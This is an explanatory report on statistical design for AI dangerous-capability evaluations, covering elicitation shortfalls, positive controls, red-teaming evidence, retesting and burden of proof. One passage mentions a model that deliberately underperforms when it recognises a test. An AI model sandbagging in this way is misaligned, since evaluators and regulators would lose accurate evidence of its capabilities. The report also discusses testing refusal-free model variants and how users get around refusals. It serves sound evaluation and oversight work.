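Researchers have traditionally analysed non-inferiority trials in two ways. The first counts every patient in their assigned group, which preserves the balance that random assignment created but includes people who never took the drug. The second, called a per-protocol analysis, includes only patients who followed the instructions. In the example above, it would recover the full 10-point difference if the patients who skipped their tablets were otherwise like the rest.

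Leaving out patients who stop treatment can hide a difference between two drugs. Suppose 100 patients take each drug. On the old drug, all 100 finish the course and 80 recover. On the new drug, 80 finish and 64 of them recover, while 20 stop because of side effects and only 8 of them recover. A per-protocol analysis, which here counts only the patients who finish, finds a recovery rate of 80% for both drugs. An analysis of all the patients finds 80% for the old drug and 72% for the new one.

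A claim of non-inferiority is more convincing when both analyses support it, because either one can hide a difference that the other would reveal. The claim could still be wrong, however, because an insensitive measure of recovery would distort both analyses.

The European Medicines Agency's draft instead asks researchers to include all randomised patients in most cases and to stop using per-protocol analysis by default. They should decide in advance how to handle each kind of departure from the plan. For example, they should not count a patient's switch to the other drug as part of the original treatment. They should also avoid filling in missing results from the same distribution in both groups, because this makes the groups look more alike.

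In the Hong trial, AI's effect on cell culture was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly or finished early. Diligent people may get more from a model, or the participants who met these criteria may have differed between the two groups in other ways. Anyone worried about a determined user would want to see the results for both this subgroup and all participants.

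### What lowers a capability score

Evaluators have to bring out a model's ability before they can measure it. This is called elicitation, and it includes prompting the model, training it further, and giving it tools and time. A model may fail a task because the prompt was vague, because it could not run code or search the web, or because the evaluators stopped it too early. A more persistent user might have succeeded with the same model.

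Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that refuses every hazardous request scores zero regardless of its capability, and a user who gets around the refusals has access to that full capability. To measure capability, evaluators need a version of the model that does not refuse, like the one Anthropic used in its uplift trial. They need a separate test of whether the refusals hold up under attack.

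Safe stand-in tasks can also overstate or understate a model's capability. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether scores on a stand-in predict scores on similar tasks, and suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data. That is a weak requirement for a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability, because a stand-in that just meets it leaves almost three-quarters of the variation in those scores unexplained.

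To see what a shortfall does to a reversed null, return to the model that succeeds at 20% of hazardous tasks, the rate that counts as dangerous. Suppose weak elicitation brings out only three-quarters of its ability, so it succeeds at 15% of tasks in the test. The evaluators presume danger and use a 5% significance level. By the normal approximation, the dangerous model passes this often:

| Tasks | Full elicitation | Three-quarters of ability brought out |
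|---|---|---|
| 133 | 5% | 41% |
| 368 | 5% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5% | Over 99% |

Evaluators who knew the size of the shortfall could allow for it by lowering the limit from 20% to 15%. They would then need 117 tasks instead of 83 to give a harmless model an 80% chance of passing. But evaluators seldom know how large the shortfall is, and they cannot find out by running more tasks in the same way.

### How much better elicitation raises scores

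In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured one part of the shortfall. They gave six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, much larger budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026.

Each model made ten attempts at every task in five benchmarks. In five attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other five they did not. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget to the study's limit:

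| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

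The two large gains exceed the 10-point margin in this report's main example. The usual token budgets for the software benchmarks were already high, which may explain their small gains, but HealthBench scores barely changed with over 600 times as many tokens. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction and have to measure the effect on each test.

Some of the figures call for caution because the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and gains varied widely between models on both benchmarks with large gains. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was correct, so someone who could not tell the right answer from the wrong ones would get less from the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it did not. The larger gain may be more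 realistic for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked, and the smaller one for planning an experiment that the user cannot yet run.

On a set of 71 security challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the larger budget was too small to reach the limits of their hacking ability.

A fixed budget can also bias a comparison between an old model and a new one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept gaining from extra tokens. A developer who tested both generations on a small budget would underestimate how much more capable the new one was. In a non-inferiority test, this bias toward finding no difference could help the new model qualify as "similarly safe". McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

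Besides time, evaluators have to get the scaffold right, meaning the software that prompts a model, connects it to tools and manages its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds. Five models each made three attempts at 139 general-assistant questions with every scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

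A software fault stopped many of Opus's runs under the two better scaffolds, which hid half of the larger gap. That gap is 14 points if the stopped runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are excluded. On the easier questions, the fault widened the gap instead, and excluding the affected runs cut it from 13 points to 3. Counting the stopped runs as failures resembles an analysis of everyone assigned to a treatment, and excluding them resembles a per-protocol analysis. Starace reported both, so readers can see how much the results depended on the fault.

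This was a small project by an independent researcher, and the scaffold that did worst on the harder questions also had different tools from the other two, so the scaffold's design may not explain the whole gap. But other studies also found that scores depend on elicitation. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that, on some tasks, elicitation made more difference than the model version.

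Some scores are less sensitive to the scaffold. Starace also cites a study with 62,808 observations in which scaffolds had little effect on safety benchmarks once the question format was the same. In a comparison of 33 scaffolds, the ranking of systems stayed stable even though their absolute scores did not carry over. A claim that one model outranks another may therefore hold up better when the scaffold changes than a claim that a model is below a fixed threshold.

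Nobody can try every prompt and tool, so evaluators need a stopping point. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties elicitation effort to the resources likely misusers would have. This standard is sensible, but outsiders can check whether the developer met it only if the developer states what those resources are.

### Positive controls

A more direct safeguard is to run the test on something that should fail it. The FDA applies this to claims that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. Similar rates of the side effect on the drug and a placebo are convincing only if the trial would have detected it, so the trial should ordinarily include a third group, called a positive control, that takes a drug known to cause it.

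In a capability test, the positive control is a model known to have the capability. Evaluators test it with the same prompts, tools, time limits and scoring as the model under evaluation, and record how often they detect the capability. If they usually miss it, a low score from the other model is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

The control also needs enough runs. If evaluators detect the capability in five runs out of five, they can conclude at the 5% level only that the detection rate is above 55%. Showing that it is above 90% takes 29 successes in a row. The null hypothesis is reversed here too, because the evaluators presume their test misses dangerous models until the data show otherwise.

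The best control is a model just above the danger threshold. A model far above it is easy to detect, so success with one does not show that the test would catch a model that only just crosses it. But a model just above the threshold may not exist. If no model has yet crossed the threshold, evaluators have to train one for a narrower version of the capability or test a related, less dangerous skill instead. Human experts can confirm that the tasks are solvable, but not that the prompts and tools bring out what a model can do.

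An uplift trial could include a third group that receives help known to work, such as coaching from an experienced scientist. The Hong trial had no such group, and few of its participants completed the core tasks. If coached novices had also failed, the trial would have been too hard or too short to show uplift from any source. If they had often succeeded, the lack of a difference between the other two groups would have been stronger evidence that AI gave little uplift.

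### What a clean result is worth

Kaur's paper on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, gives a formula for the evidence in a clean result. It needs two rates:

- q₁ is the chance that the procedure draws out harmful behaviour from a dangerous model.
- q₀ is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one.

The procedure fails to find harm with probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second. If n independent runs all find nothing, the ratio of the two probabilities is:

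[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The smaller this ratio, the stronger the evidence of safety. Kaur expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The last column below assumes the evaluators began with even odds.

| q₁ | q₀ | Clean runs | Evidence (bits) | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
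| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 50% |

These rates are illustrative, but they show that a high detection rate is not enough. If a procedure catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 85% of acceptable ones, five clean runs provide less evidence than a single clean run of the more selective procedure. An acceptable model would also produce five clean runs only about once in 13,000 attempts, so in practice a procedure that required them would flag nearly every model.

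Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the detection rate. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because evaluators need models they already know to be acceptable. If they know only an upper bound on q₀, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A second run by the same team with the same methods will probably miss whatever the first one missed. Kaur therefore recommends starting again with a different operator or random seed and sharing nothing between runs. The control must also behave like the model under test. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test would make q₁ look higher than it is.

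### Showing safety in several domains

Developers usually have to test for dangerous capabilities in several domains, such as biology, chemistry and hacking. To claim that a model is safe in every domain, they do not need a stricter significance level for each test. The reasoning is the same as for TOST. A model that is dangerous in even one domain can be declared safe only if it passes that domain's test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

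Requiring a model to pass every test lowers power. If a harmless model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Raising the overall chance to 80% requires about 96% power in each domain. In the example with rates of 10% and 20%, this takes 138 tasks per domain instead of 83. If the results are positively correlated, so that a model that scores low in one domain tends to score low in the others, the chance of passing all five is higher than 33%.

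The developer does need to correct for multiple tests if it makes a separate claim about each domain. Without that correction, a model that is dangerous in all five domains has a 23% chance of being falsely declared safe in at least one. A reader who sees "safe in chemistry" needs to know how many domains the developer tested and what the other results were.

Under the presumption of safety, extra domains increase false alarms instead. A harmless model has a 23% chance of looking dangerous in at least one of five tests at the 5% level. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test would use 1%. But with 69 tasks per domain, this raises the chance of missing a danger in a given domain from 20% to 37%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise against strict corrections in uplift studies and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected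 p-values. Readers can then see a possible danger that the correction would hide.

### Retesting until a model passes

Repeating a test until the model passes makes a dangerous model more likely to be cleared, because one success is enough, while requiring it to pass several tests makes this less likely. A dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The risk is much higher when elicitation is weak. The model in the earlier table that passed 41% of 133-task tests would pass at least one of three tries about 79% of the time.

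Regulators can limit this by requiring a developer to combine the results of all its tests, so that ten tests of 133 tasks count as one test of 1,330. They can also set the number of tries in advance and divide the permitted error among them. Allowing 0.5% for each of ten tries keeps the total below 5%, but each test then needs 165 tasks instead of 83 to give a harmless model an 80% chance of passing. Both rules depend on the developer registering each test before running it, because otherwise nobody else can count the failures.

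The European Medicines Agency warns that recalculating the sample size during a non-inferiority trial can also lead to substantially more false claims of non-inferiority, even if the researchers don't know which patients are in which group. It wants researchers to avoid this unless they use a method that controls the error rate.

A developer should be able to fix a software fault like the one in Starace's study and run the test again, because such a fault could make the score meaningless. But developers have more reason to look for faults after a failure than after a pass. If evaluators carried out an agreed list of checks after every test, whatever the result, developers would lose much of the advantage of looking selectively.

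Unlike a repeat under the same conditions, a retest with better tools or prompts is meant to find ability that the first test missed. If the score rises, the higher score is usually the better guide to what a determined user could achieve. But keeping the highest of many noisy scores produces more false alarms, just as keeping the lowest produces more false clearances, so evaluators should confirm an unusually high score with new tasks.

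## Setting the error rates and handling inconclusive results

Anyone who designs a safety test chooses which hypothesis to presume, how large each error rate may be, and what to do when the result is inconclusive. People often treat these three choices as a single choice about the burden of proof.

### When a presumption of safety protects better

Suppose again that a 10% success rate on hazardous tasks is harmless and a 20% rate is dangerous. One regulator presumes safety but requires a 5% significance level and 95% power. This takes about 133 tasks, and a dangerous model passes 5% of the time. Another regulator presumes danger but allows a 25% significance level, which the EPA accepts in some fish tests. With the same 133 tasks, a dangerous model passes 25% of the time, and a harmless one fails about 0.2% of the time.

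The power requirement works only if the regulator enforces it. If a developer runs 20 tasks instead of 133, the regulator has to treat a low score as inconclusive, not as a pass, as planners do with weak surveys under MARSSIM's Scenario B.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman, whom Adelman quotes at length, advised testers in a 1950 textbook to decide first which error is more important to avoid, and then to choose the null hypothesis so that making that error means wrongly rejecting it. His advice determines which hypothesis to presume, but not how rare either error should be.

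### The case for presuming danger

One argument is that some harm, such as extinction, is irreversible, whereas a regulator can end a delay when better data arrive. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty.

This contrast is weaker when the product saves lives, because the deaths of patients waiting for a useful drug are also irreversible. Adelman accepts that overregulation may sometimes do more harm than underregulation. Irreversibility therefore justifies a presumption of danger mainly where delay does little harm.

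A second argument is that the tested party knows more about its product and can buy more data. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company might exploit this knowledge. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and gives a useless drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the trials have 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

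In this model, a test deters bad products only if its false clearance rate is below the cost of the test divided by the profit from passing. A $2 million evaluation that allows a developer to earn $1 billion would need a rate below 0.2%, so presuming danger at the usual 5% significance level would not be enough.

Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows how good its product is. That assumption fits a drug company with years of internal research better than an AI developer that cannot predict what a new model will do. The calculation also leaves out fines and lawsuits after release, which would deter some bad applicants.

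### The case for presuming safety

Delaying a model costs money and withholds its benefits, and proving that a model is not dangerous is sometimes too expensive. Kaur considers a developer who can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and assumes that an acceptable model causes harm half as often as a dangerous one. If the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by less than half even when no prompt produces harm. Regulators who presume danger and accept only this kind of evidence would in effect ban such a model.

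But presuming safety does not solve this problem, because the same test would clear almost every model, including the dangerous ones. Kaur proposes relying on other kinds of evidence for very rare harms.

The burden of proof also falls hardest on small developers. An uplift trial with 446 people per group costs about the same whoever runs it, and with 80% power a harmless model fails a fifth of the time. A large company can absorb the cost of a failed trial, but it might ruin a small one. Bates and colleagues show that cautious firms may stay out of such a scheme even when their products are good. The result is theoretical, so we can't infer from it how many firms would stay out. Vecchione (2011), in *Science for the Environment*, reports a broader objection that demanding outright proof of safety could undermine innovation.

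Small developers with weak models have some protection, because a model far inside the margin needs less data to pass. Regulators could also pay for the tests, but this would weaken the deterrent against submitting bad products. If applying costs a company almost nothing, even a small chance of passing makes it worthwhile.

### Mayo's rules for negative results

Regulators can also keep the ordinary null hypothesis and read negative results more carefully. In 1985 the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards*, proposed two rules for interpreting a non-significant result:

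- It is poor evidence that the increase in risk is below a given amount if such a result would be common even with an increase that large.
- It is good evidence that the increase is below that amount if such a result would be rare with an increase that large.

Mayo applied them to a trial of oral contraceptives in Puerto Rico. Nine of about 5,000 women on the pill developed blood-clotting disease, compared with eight of about 5,000 using other methods. The researchers reported no significant difference.

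If the pill caused 2 extra cases per 10,000 women, a difference at least this small would occur 50% of the time, so the trial could not rule that increase out. If it caused 2 extra cases per 1,000, Mayo calculates that such a result would occur only 2% of the time. (The figure is nearer 4% after allowing for the greater variation at the higher rate.) The trial was therefore good evidence against the larger increase.

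Mayo estimates that ruling out 1 extra case per 10,000 would have taken about a million women per group. The two-group formula gives about two million for 80% power.

The second rule amounts to a non-inferiority test if "rare" means 5% or less. Mayo mainly argues that the public can decide which increase matters and statisticians can determine objectively whether the data rule it out. A regulator still has to decide what to do about a pill that might cause 2 extra cases per 10,000.

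### Whether significance testing is biased against regulation

Some environmentalists want regulators to correct the bias they see in standard tests by relaxing the significance level, so that weaker signs of harm count. Adelman warns that this can add many false alarms while preventing few false clearances. The 20-task test shows when that happens:

| Highest score that passes | False alarm at a 10% rate | False clearance at a 20% rate |
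|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 32.3% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 60.8% | 6.9% |
| 0 | 87.8% | 1.2% |

Lowering the passing score from 4 to 3 adds 9 points of false alarms and removes 22 points of false clearances. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 28 points of false alarms and removes only 14 points of false clearances. Lowering the score is therefore worthwhile at first, but later only if false clearances are much worse than false alarms.

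Adelman prefers an equivalence test, but he expects some environmentalists to object that a margin permits a small amount of toxicity. He replies that the usual significance level is just as arbitrary, and that an agency has to set a margin openly. He also points out that scientists can't use a significance level to decide how to weigh a rat experiment against a study of exposed workers.

The bias comes from convention, so regulators could remove most of it by reversing the null or by requiring high power.

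### Costs and prior odds

A regulator can calculate how much evidence to require instead of starting from the conventional 5%. Kaur's version uses L, the harm from a false clearance divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and O₀, the odds before the test that the model is dangerous.

Releasing the model is the cheaper choice if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. A test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability with a dangerous model divided by its probability with an acceptable one. The regulator should therefore release the model if:

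likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀)

In Kaur's example, a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds that the model is dangerous are even, so those odds must fall to 1/100 or lower before the model is cleared. If a dangerous model causes harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, and reaching 1/100 takes 915 clean trials. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05% it takes 9,204, and with 0.01% and 0.005% it takes 92,097.

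Changing the prior odds changes the answer:

| Prior odds of danger | Chance that the model is dangerous | Clean trials needed at rates of 1% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 458 |
| Even | 50% | 915 |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 1,372 |

These figures assume that the test produces no harm. A model with the acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without causing harm, so requiring zero harms would fail nearly all such models.

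The same formula can allow for harmful outputs, each of which adds about 139 trials to the requirement. An acceptable model produces one every 200 trials on average, so it passes after about 3,000 trials. A dangerous model produces one every 100 trials on average, so its requirement grows faster than its number of completed trials. Even if its developer could keep testing indefinitely, it would have at most a 1% chance of ever passing. Developers can therefore add trials until a model passes without the usual increase in false passes, provided that the trials are independent and all of them count.

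The formula also shows the relative weights that a 5% significance level implies for the two errors. At even prior odds, the 20-task rule that presumes safety is the best choice only if a false clearance is between 0.2 and 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule that presumes danger is best if a false clearance is between 4.7 and 10.5 times as bad. If it is 100 times as bad, no score on 20 tasks is enough to clear a model.

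### Who would choose the prior

With no data, the regulator releases the model if L × O₀ is 1 or less and withholds it otherwise. So there is still a presumption, but it now depends on two numbers that people can dispute. In the table above, a developer who persuaded the regulator that the prior odds were 1 to 100 would not have to test.

The developer probably has the best information about those odds and a strong reason to understate them. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that a regulator who asks can't be sure of a truthful answer. It proposes offering a menu of tests with different costs and terms, so that the tested party's choice reveals something about its beliefs.

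The prior also depends on the test, because an easy test attracts worse applicants. In the drug example, companies with useless drugs apply when approval is worth $1 billion and the error rate is 5%, but not when the rate is 0.5%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator who accounts for this effect when choosing a significance threshold.

A regulator could base the prior on how earlier, similar models turned out, and publish the verdict for a range of priors. Disagreement about the prior matters only if the verdict changes across that range, in which case the regulator should say which prior it used and why. For a new kind of capability there may be no useful record, and choosing the prior is then mostly a judgement about how cautious to be.

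### Bayesian equivalence tests

Bayesian equivalence tests also use a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true difference. Analysts update it with the data and check how much of the updated distribution lies within the margin.

In the earlier comparison of two model versions on 1,000 items, the observed loss was 0.6 points and the margin was 2. With a flat prior, which favours no value, the probability that the true loss is 2 points or more is about 7%, the same as the p-value from TOST's upper test. *A Comparison of the Bayesian Posterior Probability and the Frequentist p-Value* (2025) finds more generally that the two values converge as the prior becomes less informative.

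An informative prior can change the conclusion. If the prior is a bell curve centred on no loss, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability falls below 1%. If the curve is centred on a 2-point loss, the probability rises to 15%. A developer would prefer the first prior, and a cautious regulator might insist on the second.

Two other Bayesian methods are common. In one, researchers declare equivalence if an interval containing, say, 95% of the updated distribution lies within the margin. The other uses a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data shift the odds towards equivalence. A 2021 simulation study recommended Bayes factors because TOST rarely found equivalence in small samples.

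Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after setting every method to the same maximum rate of false equivalence. Both Bayesian methods then performed almost identically to the best non-Bayesian test, however wide the prior was. TOST was weaker when the samples were small or the margin was narrow. Keeping the false equivalence rate to 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the scenario. The original study had used thresholds of 3 and 10, so much of the Bayes factor's apparent advantage came from allowing a higher rate of false equivalence.

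A Bayesian test appeals to a regulator mainly because it produces a probability of danger that can be combined with the costs, but it does not make scarce data more informative.

### Safe, dangerous or inconclusive

Neyman also described a test that lets researchers accept the hypothesis, reject it or "remain in doubt". According to *REACT to NHST* (2023), he did not develop the idea, but later statisticians did. They found that a three-way test can limit both error rates at once, which an ordinary test with a fixed amount of data often cannot. *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously* (2018) shows how to build such a test from a confidence region.

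In the 20-task example, evaluators can combine the cut-offs from the two presumptions:

| Successes | Verdict | Probability at a 10% rate | Probability at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 to 4 | Inconclusive | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| 5 or more | Dangerous | 4.3% | 37.0% |

False clearances and false alarms are now both below 5%, but most results are inconclusive. *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (2019) counts an inconclusive result as a third kind of error, and evaluators should report how often it would happen. With 133 tasks, the two cut-offs nearly meet, so few results are inconclusive.

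If a model's true rate is 15%, a test of 1,000 tasks could show both that its rate is above 10% and that it is below 20%, so the model would count as both dangerous and safe. Evaluators can avoid this by using a single limit. If the limit is 20%, a model counts as safe when the data show a lower rate and dangerous when they show a higher one. With 20 tasks, it must succeed on at least eight to count as dangerous.

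*Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes a similar method for effects that could be too low, too high or practically zero. The tests for "too low" and "too high" each use half the significance level, because an effect near zero could fail in either direction. In a safety test, only one direction is harmful, so the level does not need to be halved. Fitzgerald also wants independent experts or stakeholders to set the margin.

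Fitzgerald's data suggest that inconclusive results are common even in leading journals. He re-examined 876 estimates that economists had used to support claims of no effect. Depending on the method, 36% to 63% of them failed equivalence tests that used wide margins, more often because the estimates were imprecise than because the effects were large.

### What happens after an inconclusive result

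The three-way rule works like a presumption of safety if regulators let models with inconclusive results go straight to market, and like a presumption of danger if they keep those models off it. Regulators also have options in between.

**More testing.** Evaluators could follow an inconclusive 20-task test with 133 new tasks and limit both errors in the second test to 5%. The overall false clearance rate would be about 4%, but the false alarm rate would be 8.5%, because a harmless model could fail at either stage. Evaluators who want both rates below 5% need to plan the two stages together. They also need a deadline and a default verdict, since results for a model near the limit could remain inconclusive for a very long time.

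**Provisional safeguards.** Several AI developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk and received additional mitigations.

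The value of this option depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a false clearance is 10 times as bad as withholding a harmless model, and the prior odds are even. If the only options are to release or withhold, a model should be released only if it has no successes in 20 tasks. Now suppose safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm and burden the users of a harmless model a fifth as much as withholding it would. Models with up to two successes should then be released with safeguards, and no score is low enough to justify release without them.

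A harmless model's chance of reaching users rises from 12% to 68%, and a dangerous model's from 1% to 21%. But the dangerous model does a tenth of the harm, and the policy's average loss falls by about a third. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, models with one or two successes should not be released. A developer who relies on safeguards therefore has to prove that they work, and an inconclusive test of them would not be enough.

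**Limited release.** A regulator can also let the evidence determine how widely a company may sell its product, as in the opening scenario of *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026). Bates and colleagues propose a licence that caps the company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. They set the caps so that, on average, a licence for a bad product is worth no more than the test costs.

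For a 20-task test that costs $10 million, one such scheme multiplies that cost by how much more probable the score is with a harmless model than with a dangerous one:

| Successes | Maximum profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | $105 million |
| 1 | $47 million |
| 2 | $21 million |
| 3 | $9 million |
| 4 | $4 million |
| 5 or more | Below $2 million |

A developer would earn at most $10 million on average from a dangerous model, which only covers the cost of the test, but could earn about $34 million from a harmless one. Scores from one to four now lead to different outcomes instead of the same one.

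However, a cap on profit does not limit harm, because a model that helps one person build a weapon could do enormous damage while earning very little. To manage that risk, the regulator would have to limit who can use the model and what they can do with it, and be able to withdraw access if later tests go badly. Neither is possible once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.
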